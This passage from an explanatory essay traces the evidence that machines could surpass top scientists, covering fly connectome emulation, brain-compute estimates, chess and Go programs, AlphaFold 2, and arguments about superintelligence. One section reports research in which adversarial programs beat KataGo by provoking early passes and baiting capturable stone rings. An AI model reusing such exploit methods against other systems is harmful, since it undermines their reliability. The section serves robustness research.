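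Separate controllers move the legs, not the brain model. Eon's team took these controllers, which were trained to imitate the walking of real flies, from the existing body simulation and changed them slightly. The simulated fly also has a visual system, but Eon calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects behaviour. The company says the result does not prove that structure alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* raises the related problem that the model seemed to have no equivalent of a spinal cord.

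In *The digital sphinx*, University of Washington researchers responded with a deliberately absurd experiment. They attached the worm's 302-neuron connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's neural activity into leg movements. The fly walked, but worms have no legs, so its walking can't have come from a copied walking circuit. The researchers concluded that the trained network had done all the learning.

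A convincing animation is therefore very weak evidence that anyone has copied a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues class a model that only matches an animal's behaviour as a simulation, and reserve the term "emulation" for models whose behaviour has the same internal causes as the animal's.

The peer reviewers of *The digital sphinx* mostly agreed with its warning but thought it had the same weakness as the work it attacked. *The digital sphinx* suggested that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's, but didn't test one. One reviewer noted that the worm crawls by rhythmic movements, so its circuits might have supplied a useful rhythm. Shiu and colleagues ran a control of this kind in 2024 by shuffling the fly's connections. Their model, which had no body, is much better evidence about wiring than the video that made it famous.

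Better maps have since become available. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (*Nature*, June 2026) covers a fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord. It shows that sensory neurons in a body part are the main influence on that part's motor neurons. Much of the control that Eon's trained controllers replaced is therefore in the cord.

In September, a map of over 166,000 neurons in a male fly prompted many people to connect fly brains to video games. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, took the games as proof of the map's practical value. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault disagreed in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). He found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could trace did not run all the way from sensation to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had been overtrained on one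 song and couldn't play others.

Two preprints from the autumn examine more closely what the wiring contributes. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reports behaviour without training. *The cyborg fly* (2026) reports that reflexes survive in a body with engineered actuators, but that coordination needs stand-ins. If other teams confirm these results, wiring alone may be enough to produce only a fly's simplest behaviour.

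### From flies to mammals

No one is close to a complete map of a mammal's brain. In 2025 a large collaboration published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. That piece has about as many neurons as a fly's whole brain, and is roughly 0.2% of the mouse's brain by volume. A computer detected the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. It contains about 16,000 neurons, along with other cells, and people have fully checked 104 of the neurons.

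The estimated cost of mapping a mouse brain has fallen quickly. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust expected a complete map to take up to 17 years, with imaging costing $200–300 million and human checking another $7–21 billion. The article suggests that five years and $100 million might now be enough, because of a method of swelling brain tissue so that ordinary light can show the connections, proteins that give each neuron its own colour, and an AI program that traces neurons. But nobody has yet done it at that price, and the article was written by an enthusiast for the technology.

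A complete map would still not show how the neurons behave. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons and around a million of the mouse's, or 1%. Physical limits may make it impossible to record a whole mouse brain. They hope researchers can instead learn from worms, flies and young zebrafish how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure, and then apply the same rules to larger brains.

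They rated existing brain models in ten respects, and none scored well in all ten. It is still unclear which details a faithful copy needs. They describe complete emulation of mouse and human brains as being at the proof-of-concept stage. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so the small number of researchers may slow progress as much as the difficulty of the problem does.

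### The brain's computing power

The third step requires enough affordable computing power. The usual measure is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on real numbers that a machine performs each second.

The roboticist Hans Moravec needed an estimate of the brain's computing power for his forecasts, and he started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Moravec knew from his work on robot vision that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

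His method's advantage is that it measures useful work rather than biological detail. But it relies on two assumptions, either of which could be badly wrong: that robot vision programs did everything the retina does, and that the rest of the brain does as much work per gram of tissue as the retina.

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, compares several methods. One of them counts the signals that pass through synapses:

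| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Signals per synapse each second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per signal | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Each total is the product of the figures above it. Most of the uncertainty comes from the operations per signal, because no one knows how much of what happens at a synapse matters to the result. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software.

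Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a recent AI chip, can perform roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. That is about 250 times Carlsmith's low figure, and about 40 chips would match his high one. The largest AI data centres contain hundreds of thousands of chips.

Even the high figure might be too low, because imitating one biological neuron takes an artificial network of five to eight layers. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London found this in 2021 by training networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a neuron from a rat's cortex. When they removed one kind of receptor from the simulated neuron, a much simpler network was enough, so most of the complexity came from that receptor.

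If such a network has ten million weights and must run a thousand times a second, imitating one neuron would take about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, and imitating all 86 billion would take nearly 10²¹. That would require several hundred thousand Blackwell Ultra chips, which would be extremely expensive but is now conceivable.

The calculation is probably far too pessimistic, because an artificial network is an inefficient way to imitate a neuron. The calculation also assumes that solving problems requires an exact copy of every neuron's response. A pocket calculator does arithmetic with far fewer operations than it would take to simulate the brain of someone doing the same sum.

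Memory may be a bigger obstacle than speed for a copied brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. A whole mouse brain would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which one Blackwell Ultra chip can supply, but it would also need one to two terabytes of memory. The chip has 288 gigabytes, so the model would have to be spread over four to seven chips.

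If each human neuron needed as much arithmetic and memory as a mouse neuron, a human brain would require between 10 and 140 chips for the arithmetic and between 4,500 and 9,000 for the memory. Those chips would also have to exchange signals fast enough to keep up with one another, and Zanichelli and colleagues don't estimate how hard that would be.

### The first three steps

The evidence for the first step is strong. Damage to particular brain regions makes people worse at reasoning, and no one has found any part of reasoning that happens without the brain. In the fly model, wiring and a few simple rules alone can account for some behaviour, though only reflexes such as feeding and grooming. Believers in a soul could accept that a fly's feeding is mechanical and still say that human reasoning is different.

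Support for the second step is more indirect. The models went wrong where their builders left out known physical processes or lacked measurements, and none of the failures pointed to a process that a computer could not calculate. But nobody has modelled a brain that does mathematics, so experiments haven't tested the step on the ability that matters here.

The third step seems sound for a machine that only has to perform the same tasks as the brain. Even if Carlsmith's high estimate were a thousand times too low, about 40,000 Blackwell Ultra chips would be enough, and the largest data centres contain several times as many. The step is less certain for a detailed copy, because the computing power required depends on how much detail the copy needs.

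Today's strongest AI systems avoid that uncertainty because training set their connection strengths without any map of real neurons. The slow progress with worms and flies is a serious problem for AI only if a machine must emulate the brain, as Landgrebe and Smith assume. Otherwise, it is a problem only for people who want to copy a brain.

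## 1997–2022: chess, Go and protein structure

Without copying a brain, engineers can improve a problem-solving machine with faster hardware or a better program, which now usually means a better-trained network. Three systems show how much each can achieve. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after the deadline in Simon's forecast. AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them.

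### Deep Blue

A chess program can't follow most lines of play to the end of the game, so it looks some moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. It then works backwards, assuming that each side will pick its best move.

Suppose White can play move A or move B. The program finds that Black's best reply to A leaves the game level. It then looks at B, and the first reply it tries wins White's bishop. B is already worse than A, so the program can skip Black's other replies. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the choice of move. At 126 million positions a second, looking 12 single moves ahead would take about 850 years without pruning, but about half a minute with it if the program always happened to try the best move first.

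That speed was Deep Blue's average in the longer searches of the 1997 match, according to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001). The often-quoted 200 million positions a second was typical only of quiet positions. In three minutes the machine could examine every line about 12 single moves deep, and it followed forcing lines, such as a series of checks, further.

Deep Blue scored a position by adding up the values of about 8,000 features. For a rook, these included whether an enemy pawn stood on the same file, what protected that pawn and how near the file was to the centre. The engineers set most of the values by hand, and grandmasters prepared Deep Blue's opening moves.

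Garry Kasparov beat an earlier version of IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996, but Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. IBM's team had more than doubled the number of chess chips, from 216 to 480, but spent most of the time between the matches on the rules for scoring positions. They added over 1,600 features, some in response to mistakes in the 1996 games. Because the hardware and the scoring rules both changed, we can't tell from the match which mattered more, and a one-point margin over six games is weak evidence anyway.

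The extra chips also helped less than their number suggests. Campbell and colleagues estimated that the full machine ran at only 8–12% efficiency, so 480 chips did the useful work of roughly 40 to 60. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, expected that a faster chip might let a desktop computer beat the champion. In 2006, the program Deep Fritz beat the champion, Vladimir Kramnik, on a desktop computer without any special chess chips.

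### AlphaGo's networks and search

In Go, two players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid, surrounding territory and capturing each other's stones. A player has about 250 legal moves a turn, and nobody had managed to write good rules for scoring a position.

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained networks to do this instead:

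1. They trained a *policy network* to predict which move a strong player would make, using 30 million positions from games played online. It was right 57% of the time.
2. They made a copy of this network and had it play against earlier versions of itself. After each game they adjusted its weights to make the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.
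3. They trained a *value network* to estimate who would win from a given position. Each of its 30 million training positions came from a different game, because a network trained on whole games had memorized the results.

AlphaGo used these networks in a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It explores possible continuations thousands of times, and each time starts from the current position and goes on choosing the move with the highest value of

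$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average result of move $a$ so far, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. $P(a)$ is the probability that the policy network gives the move, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. When the search reaches a new position, the value network scores it, and a cruder, faster policy also plays the game out to the end. AlphaGo averages the two results and uses the average to update $Q$ for every move on the path. After the last simulation, it plays the move it has tried most often.

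Suppose $c$ is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations. Move A has an average of 0.55, a probability of 0.5 and 80 visits, so its total is about 0.61. Move B has an average of 0.50, a probability of 0.1 and 4 visits, so its total is 0.70 and the search tries it next. If B's average stays the same for five more visits, its total falls to 0.60 and the search returns to A. The program therefore spends most of its time on promising moves but still tries those it has rarely visited.

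AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, evaluating thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

### Learning by self-play

AlphaGo had begun by imitating people. In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. It had a single network, which gave both a probability $\mathbf{p}$ for each move and an estimate $v$ of the result. Training went round a loop:

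1. The network started with random weights, so its first moves were random too.
2. The program played games against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move. From these it got a new set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, usually better than the network's own.
3. When a game ended, the rules determined the result, $z$, which was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusted the weights to reduce

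$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

5. The program played more games with the improved network.

The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. If the network had estimated 0.2 for a player who went on to win, this term would be (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term gets smaller as the network's move probabilities approach those from the search, and the last term keeps the weights $\theta$ from growing too large. The loop works because adding search makes the network play better, so there is always a slightly better player to learn from.

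After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0. People had supplied the rules, a scoring method, a network suited to a grid, and the fact that a rotated or reflected board is equivalent to the original.

Go players called some of these programs' moves alien. One reason is that professionals learn from other people's games, while AlphaGo Zero learned without them. It came to favor previously unknown corner sequences. It also learned very late to play ladders, a kind of capture that human beginners learn in their first lessons. A similar network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it after less than a day of training.

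The training goal also made some moves look strange. These programs maximized their chance of winning, not their margin, so giving up a few points for a safer win could be right even when it looked like a mistake. In the second game against Lee Sedol, commentators at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move was an error, even though that version had learned from human games.

### Faster hardware against better networks

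Silver, Hubert and colleagues then applied nearly the same method to chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Their program, AlphaZero, played chess against Stockfish, a leading program with hand-written scoring rules like Deep Blue's. Together with the Go results, these games give a much better comparison of hardware and networks than Deep Blue's two matches.

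| Match | Difference while playing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo on many machines against AlphaGo on one | 22 times as many graphics chips | Won 77% of games |
| AlphaGo Zero against the version that beat Lee Sedol | One-twelfth as many AI chips | Won all 100 games |
| AlphaZero against Stockfish at chess | 80,000 positions a second against 70 million | Won 28, drew 72, lost none |

The first match shows that extra hardware gives the same program a modest gain of about 210 points on the Elo scale. A 200-point lead on that scale means winning about three games in four. Replacing the network's design with a newer one gave AlphaGo more than 600 points.

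AlphaZero examined fewer positions than Stockfish but didn't necessarily do less computing. Evaluating one position with a large network takes far more arithmetic than adding up hand-written features, and AlphaZero ran on four of Google's AI chips while Stockfish used ordinary processors. The better network was also largely a product of faster hardware, because training took far more of it than playing did. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but in that time 5,000 chips generated practice games that would have taken a single chip more than two years.

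The network also played much worse without search. A larger AlphaGo Zero network that had trained for 40 days was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The lower rating was slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui using 176 graphics chips.

### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but measuring a protein's shape can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 takes that order as input and predicts the position of every atom except the hydrogens.

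Faster hardware had not been enough to solve this problem, because simulating the forces between atoms takes too much computing even for moderately large proteins. By about 2010, according to *Starting at Go*, researchers were turning to evidence from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other. Positions that vary together across related species are therefore probably close in space.

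AlphaFold 2 compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives and builds a table of how each pair of its amino acids is related. It revises the table repeatedly to make it geometrically consistent. For example, if amino acid A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be far from C. AlphaFold 2 then places the amino acids in space and feeds the result back through the network to refine it.

Every two years, a contest called CASP tests such programs on proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best entry. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* gives an average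 error of about 1.5 ångströms across 96 targets, so a typical prediction was better than the average suggests. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who were among the contest's assessors, called the result astonishing in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021). Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2.

AlphaFold 2 depended on human work much more than AlphaGo Zero did. Laboratories had measured the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins, and even at six months each, that is 50,000 years of work. Jumper and colleagues added to these data by having a trained network predict the shapes of about 350,000 more sequences, then training a new network on both the measured shapes and the most confident predictions. This resembles self-play, but the rules of Go determine who won a practice game, whereas only an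 experiment can show whether a predicted protein shape is right.

The prediction also leaves much of the science undone. Jumper and colleagues claim only to have solved the structure-prediction part of the protein folding problem. A biologist can know a protein's final shape without knowing which forces produced it, or how the chain folds into it so quickly when a vast number of other shapes are possible. The biologist may also still have to work out what the protein does in a cell.

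### How a weak program beat a superhuman one

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program of the early 2020s, learned by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat it. These programs played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network but had no access to its weights.

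The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. After Wang and colleagues blocked premature passes, it lost all 1,000 games.

They trained another attacker against the corrected KataGo. The attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before the capture. The attacker otherwise played so badly that amateurs beat it.

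One of the researchers, a Go expert who would otherwise have had no chance against KataGo, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. He then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online in over 90% of games without a computer's help. He won even after giving it nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions containing such rings. This almost completely stopped the original attacker until Wang and colleagues trained that attacker further. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes new attackers that also beat later networks with more than twice as much of this defensive training. One used a different method, in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones.

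| KataGo version | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original | 10 million | 72% |
| Defended, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Defended, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Defended, December 2023 (new trick) | 512 | 91% |

Faster hardware helps but doesn't solve the problem. The original KataGo still lost most of its games when it ran ten million simulations per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. The defence increased the resources needed for an attack. Much more training of the same kind might eventually make attacks impractical, but it had not done so by May 2024.

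The contest favoured the attacker, which could practise for as long as it needed against an opponent that never learned from a defeat. A human champion would probably spot the trick after a game or two. Even so, a person can see that a ring of stones is in danger by counting the empty points next to it. KataGo, whose practice games had rarely included this problem, had not learned to do so reliably. A program can be "superhuman" at Go, in the sense that it beats every person in ordinary play, and still make gross errors in unusual positions. Scientists often work on unfamiliar problems, so this kind of failure could matter more in research than in Go.

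### Poggio's objection

The MIT neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio was in Seoul when AlphaGo won there. In 2017, he told an MIT Technology Review conference that such successes were not bringing AI any closer to human intelligence. He called the systems "pretty dumb" and said that nobody could make a general intelligence by combining programs that each play a game or sort pictures.

Poggio described the programs of 2017 correctly. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. But Poggio gave too little weight to the learning method, which worked on chess, shogi and Go with almost no changes.

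People also chose the problem for each of these systems and defined what counted as success. The rules of chess and Go determine who has won, and CASP measured the distance between the predicted and actual positions of atoms. IBM's engineers used wins and losses to decide what to fix, while DeepMind's training methods used the score to adjust the networks' weights directly.

Poggio's conclusion looks much weaker in 2026. A single language model can now solve problems in many fields, and developers train such models similarly to the original AlphaGo. The model first learns to imitate people, then improves by earning rewards for answers that pass a check. Amnon Shashua, whom Poggio's programme at MIT helped train, compared the mathematics of 2026 with AlphaGo Zero. Still, training on Go could not have given the models their breadth, which comes mostly from the wide range of human writing they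 learn from.

Poggio also expected neuroscience to produce the next breakthroughs. The main advances since then have come from larger networks, more data and better training, and new discoveries about the brain have contributed little.

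## From 2010: whether machines would stop at the human level

In chess and Go, programs overtook the best human players and kept improving. The fifth step of the argument is that nothing stops machines at the human level in other kinds of problem-solving either.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave a reason to expect machines to go far beyond the human level. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

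Good expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which was a good guess. According to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he also thought it more likely than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century, but no one did. His argument assumes a machine that already far surpasses everyone, so it can't show that anyone will build one. It also doesn't show how much each new machine would improve on the one before.

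### Chalmers's premises

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) set out the argument as premises so that critics could say which one they rejected. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI within centuries.
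2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

All three assume that no disaster intervenes and that nobody decides to stop.

Chalmers gives two arguments that AI will arrive. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He grants that evolution might have needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated for anyone to repeat.

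The move from AI to AI+ is the fifth step of the argument. Chalmers thinks it will happen because people will probably create AI by an *extendible* method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible, since parents who get better at it don't produce geniuses. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because a more exact copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Training a network, which is how today's systems are made, is extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

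A critic could reply that human intelligence is already close to the highest possible, or that people happen to be unable to build systems more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers finds neither very plausible. It would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had only just reached the upper limit of intelligence.

He relies on what he calls a proportionality thesis to get from AI+ to AI++. Under this thesis, an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle to this step. The table starts with a machine exactly as capable as the best human designer and compares steady gains of 10% a generation with gains that halve each time (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on).

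| Generations | Steady 10% gains | Halving gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 |

Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers and others rely on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. Computer chips, for example, have become harder to improve. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving only because companies kept hiring more researchers. This evidence doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because AI systems that do research would be much easier to multiply than human researchers, but it casts doubt on the assumption that each generation of AI would bring steady gains.

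The prediction that machines will surpass the best scientists does not depend on an intelligence explosion, however. Even if each gain is half the size of the one before, the machine in the table ends up 21% better than the best person.

### Speed, number and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways for a machine to be better than people in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group, summarizes them:

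- A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together.
- A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do mathematics and other animals can't.

Bostrom estimated that computer components are about ten million times faster than neurons. A machine wouldn't necessarily think that much faster, because a single thought may take many operations.

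Working faster and adding more workers help with different tasks. Someone who works ten times as fast will find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching separately will find it only a little sooner than one person would.

Suppose a company has a program that does science exactly as well as one excellent scientist, and runs 10,000 copies of it at 100 times human speed. Each copy does 100 years of thinking in a year, so together they do a million. One copy does the thinking of a 40-year career in under five months.

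Much of a scientist's time goes on waiting for experiments, though, and faster thinking doesn't shorten that. If thinking takes up a share $p$ of a project and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
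| 90% | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | 1,000 | none |

A mathematician is near the bottom of this table, and a biologist who waits for mice to age is near the top. The formula assumes that the machine runs the same experiments a person would, one after another. A machine that chose better experiments, or ran many at once, would do better than the table shows.

Some thinking also has to happen in order. If a proof needs ten steps, each building on the last and each taking one mathematician a month, then 10,000 copies at ordinary speed may still need ten months, while a single copy at 100 times the speed needs about three days.

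Copies can also waste effort by doing the same thing. If a problem has 100 possible approaches and only one works, a hundred identical copies might all pick the same approach and do no better than one copy. If each picks at random, the chance that at least one of them tries the right approach is 63%. They can be sure of trying it only if they divide the approaches among themselves.

Human science seems to have similar troubles. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 5* estimated that significant advances per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000. He blamed this on limited attention, since nobody can read most of what scientists publish. A graphene researcher disagreed and thought the easy discoveries had run out. After publishing one simple experiment, this researcher found that the next had to be much more complicated. Neither produced data that could decide between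 the explanations. The difference matters because machines that read everything would largely solve the attention problem but would face the same shortage of easy discoveries.

### Aaronson's fast Einstein

In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2022) argued from speed alone that superintelligence is possible. He imagined an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. In principle, it could work by simulating Einstein's brain, though Aaronson didn't expect anyone to build AI that way.

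Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, replied that intelligence is the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, not a quantity that Einstein had a lot of. By this definition, there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. He argued that Einstein's judgement was much less impressive in quantum physics and world politics, and that thinking faster would not have improved his bad advice.

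Pinker also argued that a thousandfold gain in speed makes almost no difference to a search through all possible theories, because their number grows exponentially with their complexity, as lines of play do in chess. Aaronson answered that the simulated Einstein has the real Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts as well as the extra speed. He is right, because the real Einstein got from special to general relativity in ten years without trying every theory, and working a thousand times faster would cut that to less than four days.

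Pinker's point about experiments is better. Einstein could check general relativity against Mercury's known orbit as soon as he had the equations. But astronomers had to wait for an eclipse to test his prediction of how much the sun bends starlight, and they didn't get good measurements until 1919.

Aaronson and Pinker continued their debate in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. The mathematician Sarah Constantin pointed out that Pinker himself defends *g*, the general factor in human test scores, and asked why it couldn't extend beyond the human range. Pinker compared *g* to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines often have better sound systems too, he said, but this doesn't explain how engines work or help anyone design a "supervehicle". He added that if superintelligence meant a very high IQ, it had existed since the 1970s, when programs could already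 beat people at several parts of an IQ test.

Aaronson shifted the argument to the limits on human brains. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and a brain has to be portable and run on little energy. Natural selection also never favored people for understanding algebraic number theory. He saw no reason to think the human brain is anywhere near the physical limit.

Pinker is right that *g* tells us little about machines. But we can judge whether a machine surpasses the best scientists by comparing them at scientific work, without a single scale for all intelligence. Chalmers had already restated his argument without the word "intelligence". In that version, one ability, perhaps programming, has to help build systems with more of it, and other abilities that people care about have to rise with it. People can only find out whether those other abilities rise by testing machines.

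The evidence since 2022 favours Aaronson. The same language models have improved at programming, mathematics and many other tasks, whereas Pinker expected "just better and better gadgets", each suited to its own goal. He also remarked that nobody was using the language model GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, but people were soon using its successors for both. Aaronson had said that by 2030 we would know much more about whether such models could produce original proofs, and they had produced some by 2026.

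### Deutsch on universal minds

Deutsch, who proposed that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, has a different reason for doubting that machines could understand things people can't. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as "universal explainers", able to understand anything that has an explanation. He compares this to the universality of computers. Once a computer can run every program, a better one can only be faster or have more memory. If human minds are universal in a similar way, machines could have more speed and memory than people but no deeper kind of understanding. People can also use computers to increase their own speed and memory.

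This is a conjecture. People can carry out any program by hand, but the man in Searle's Chinese room follows one without understanding Chinese.

Even if Deutsch is right, machines could still surpass scientists. Given enough time, anyone who knows the rules of chess could analyse a position completely, but they would still lose to a grandmaster in a timed game. A proof that takes 300 years of continuous thought is out of reach for any single mathematician, while a machine that thinks 100 times as fast would need three years. A series of mathematicians could pass the work on, but each would first have to spend years learning what the others had done. Deutsch's claim is about what people could eventually understand, whereas we compare scientists by what they achieve in the time available.

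### Kelly's and Chollet's objections

The technology writer Kelly (2017) argued in *The AI Cargo Cult* that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person can do. He also thought every mind involves trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. The evolutionary psychologist Tooby (2015) had similarly claimed in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* that a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others. General language models have since overtaken many specialist programs, for example at answering questions, though not at chess.

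Neither writer gives a reason to expect machines to stop at the human level. Kelly expected AIs to exceed people in many dimensions, but not in all of them at once. Tooby thought evolution had tried only a tiny fraction of the possible programs, and he looked forward to people building others. A collection of specialist programs that together did science better than any scientist would count as AI surpassing the best human scientists.

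Kelly asked why people couldn't already be at the maximum. Chess and Go show that they aren't in those games, and the limits on brain size that Aaronson listed make it unlikely that they are in other fields. Kelly also complained that the resources going into AI were growing exponentially but its performance wasn't. Developers have had to multiply computing power to keep improving their models. But Chalmers had pointed out that whether growth looks exponential depends on the scale, since anything that doubles every year rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

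Kelly's most useful objection was to what he called "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Cells take time to grow, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. This is a good reason to doubt that a superhuman AI would cure cancer in a week. But Kelly agreed that AI would significantly speed up discovery.

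François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued against an intelligence explosion later that year. In the summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he calls intelligence "situational", meaning that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, other people and a culture. He thought the environment, not the brain, was the current bottleneck. His main example of a self-improving system was science, which he thought uses exponentially more resources but makes only steady progress, because removing one bottleneck exposes another.

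*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, pointed out that Go programs had recently improved very quickly without redesigning themselves. But a Go program can play all its practice games inside a computer, so it avoids the bottlenecks Chollet had in mind.

Chollet's argument is much stronger against an explosion than against the fifth step. If human intelligence depends heavily on culture, a machine can use that culture too, as language models do. Chollet later founded a research lab, Ndea, to build AI that speeds up scientific progress, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*. By 2026 AI companies were reporting that their models did a growing share of AI research under human direction. Good's explosion would require this, but it is not yet an explosion.

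### Amodei's list of limits

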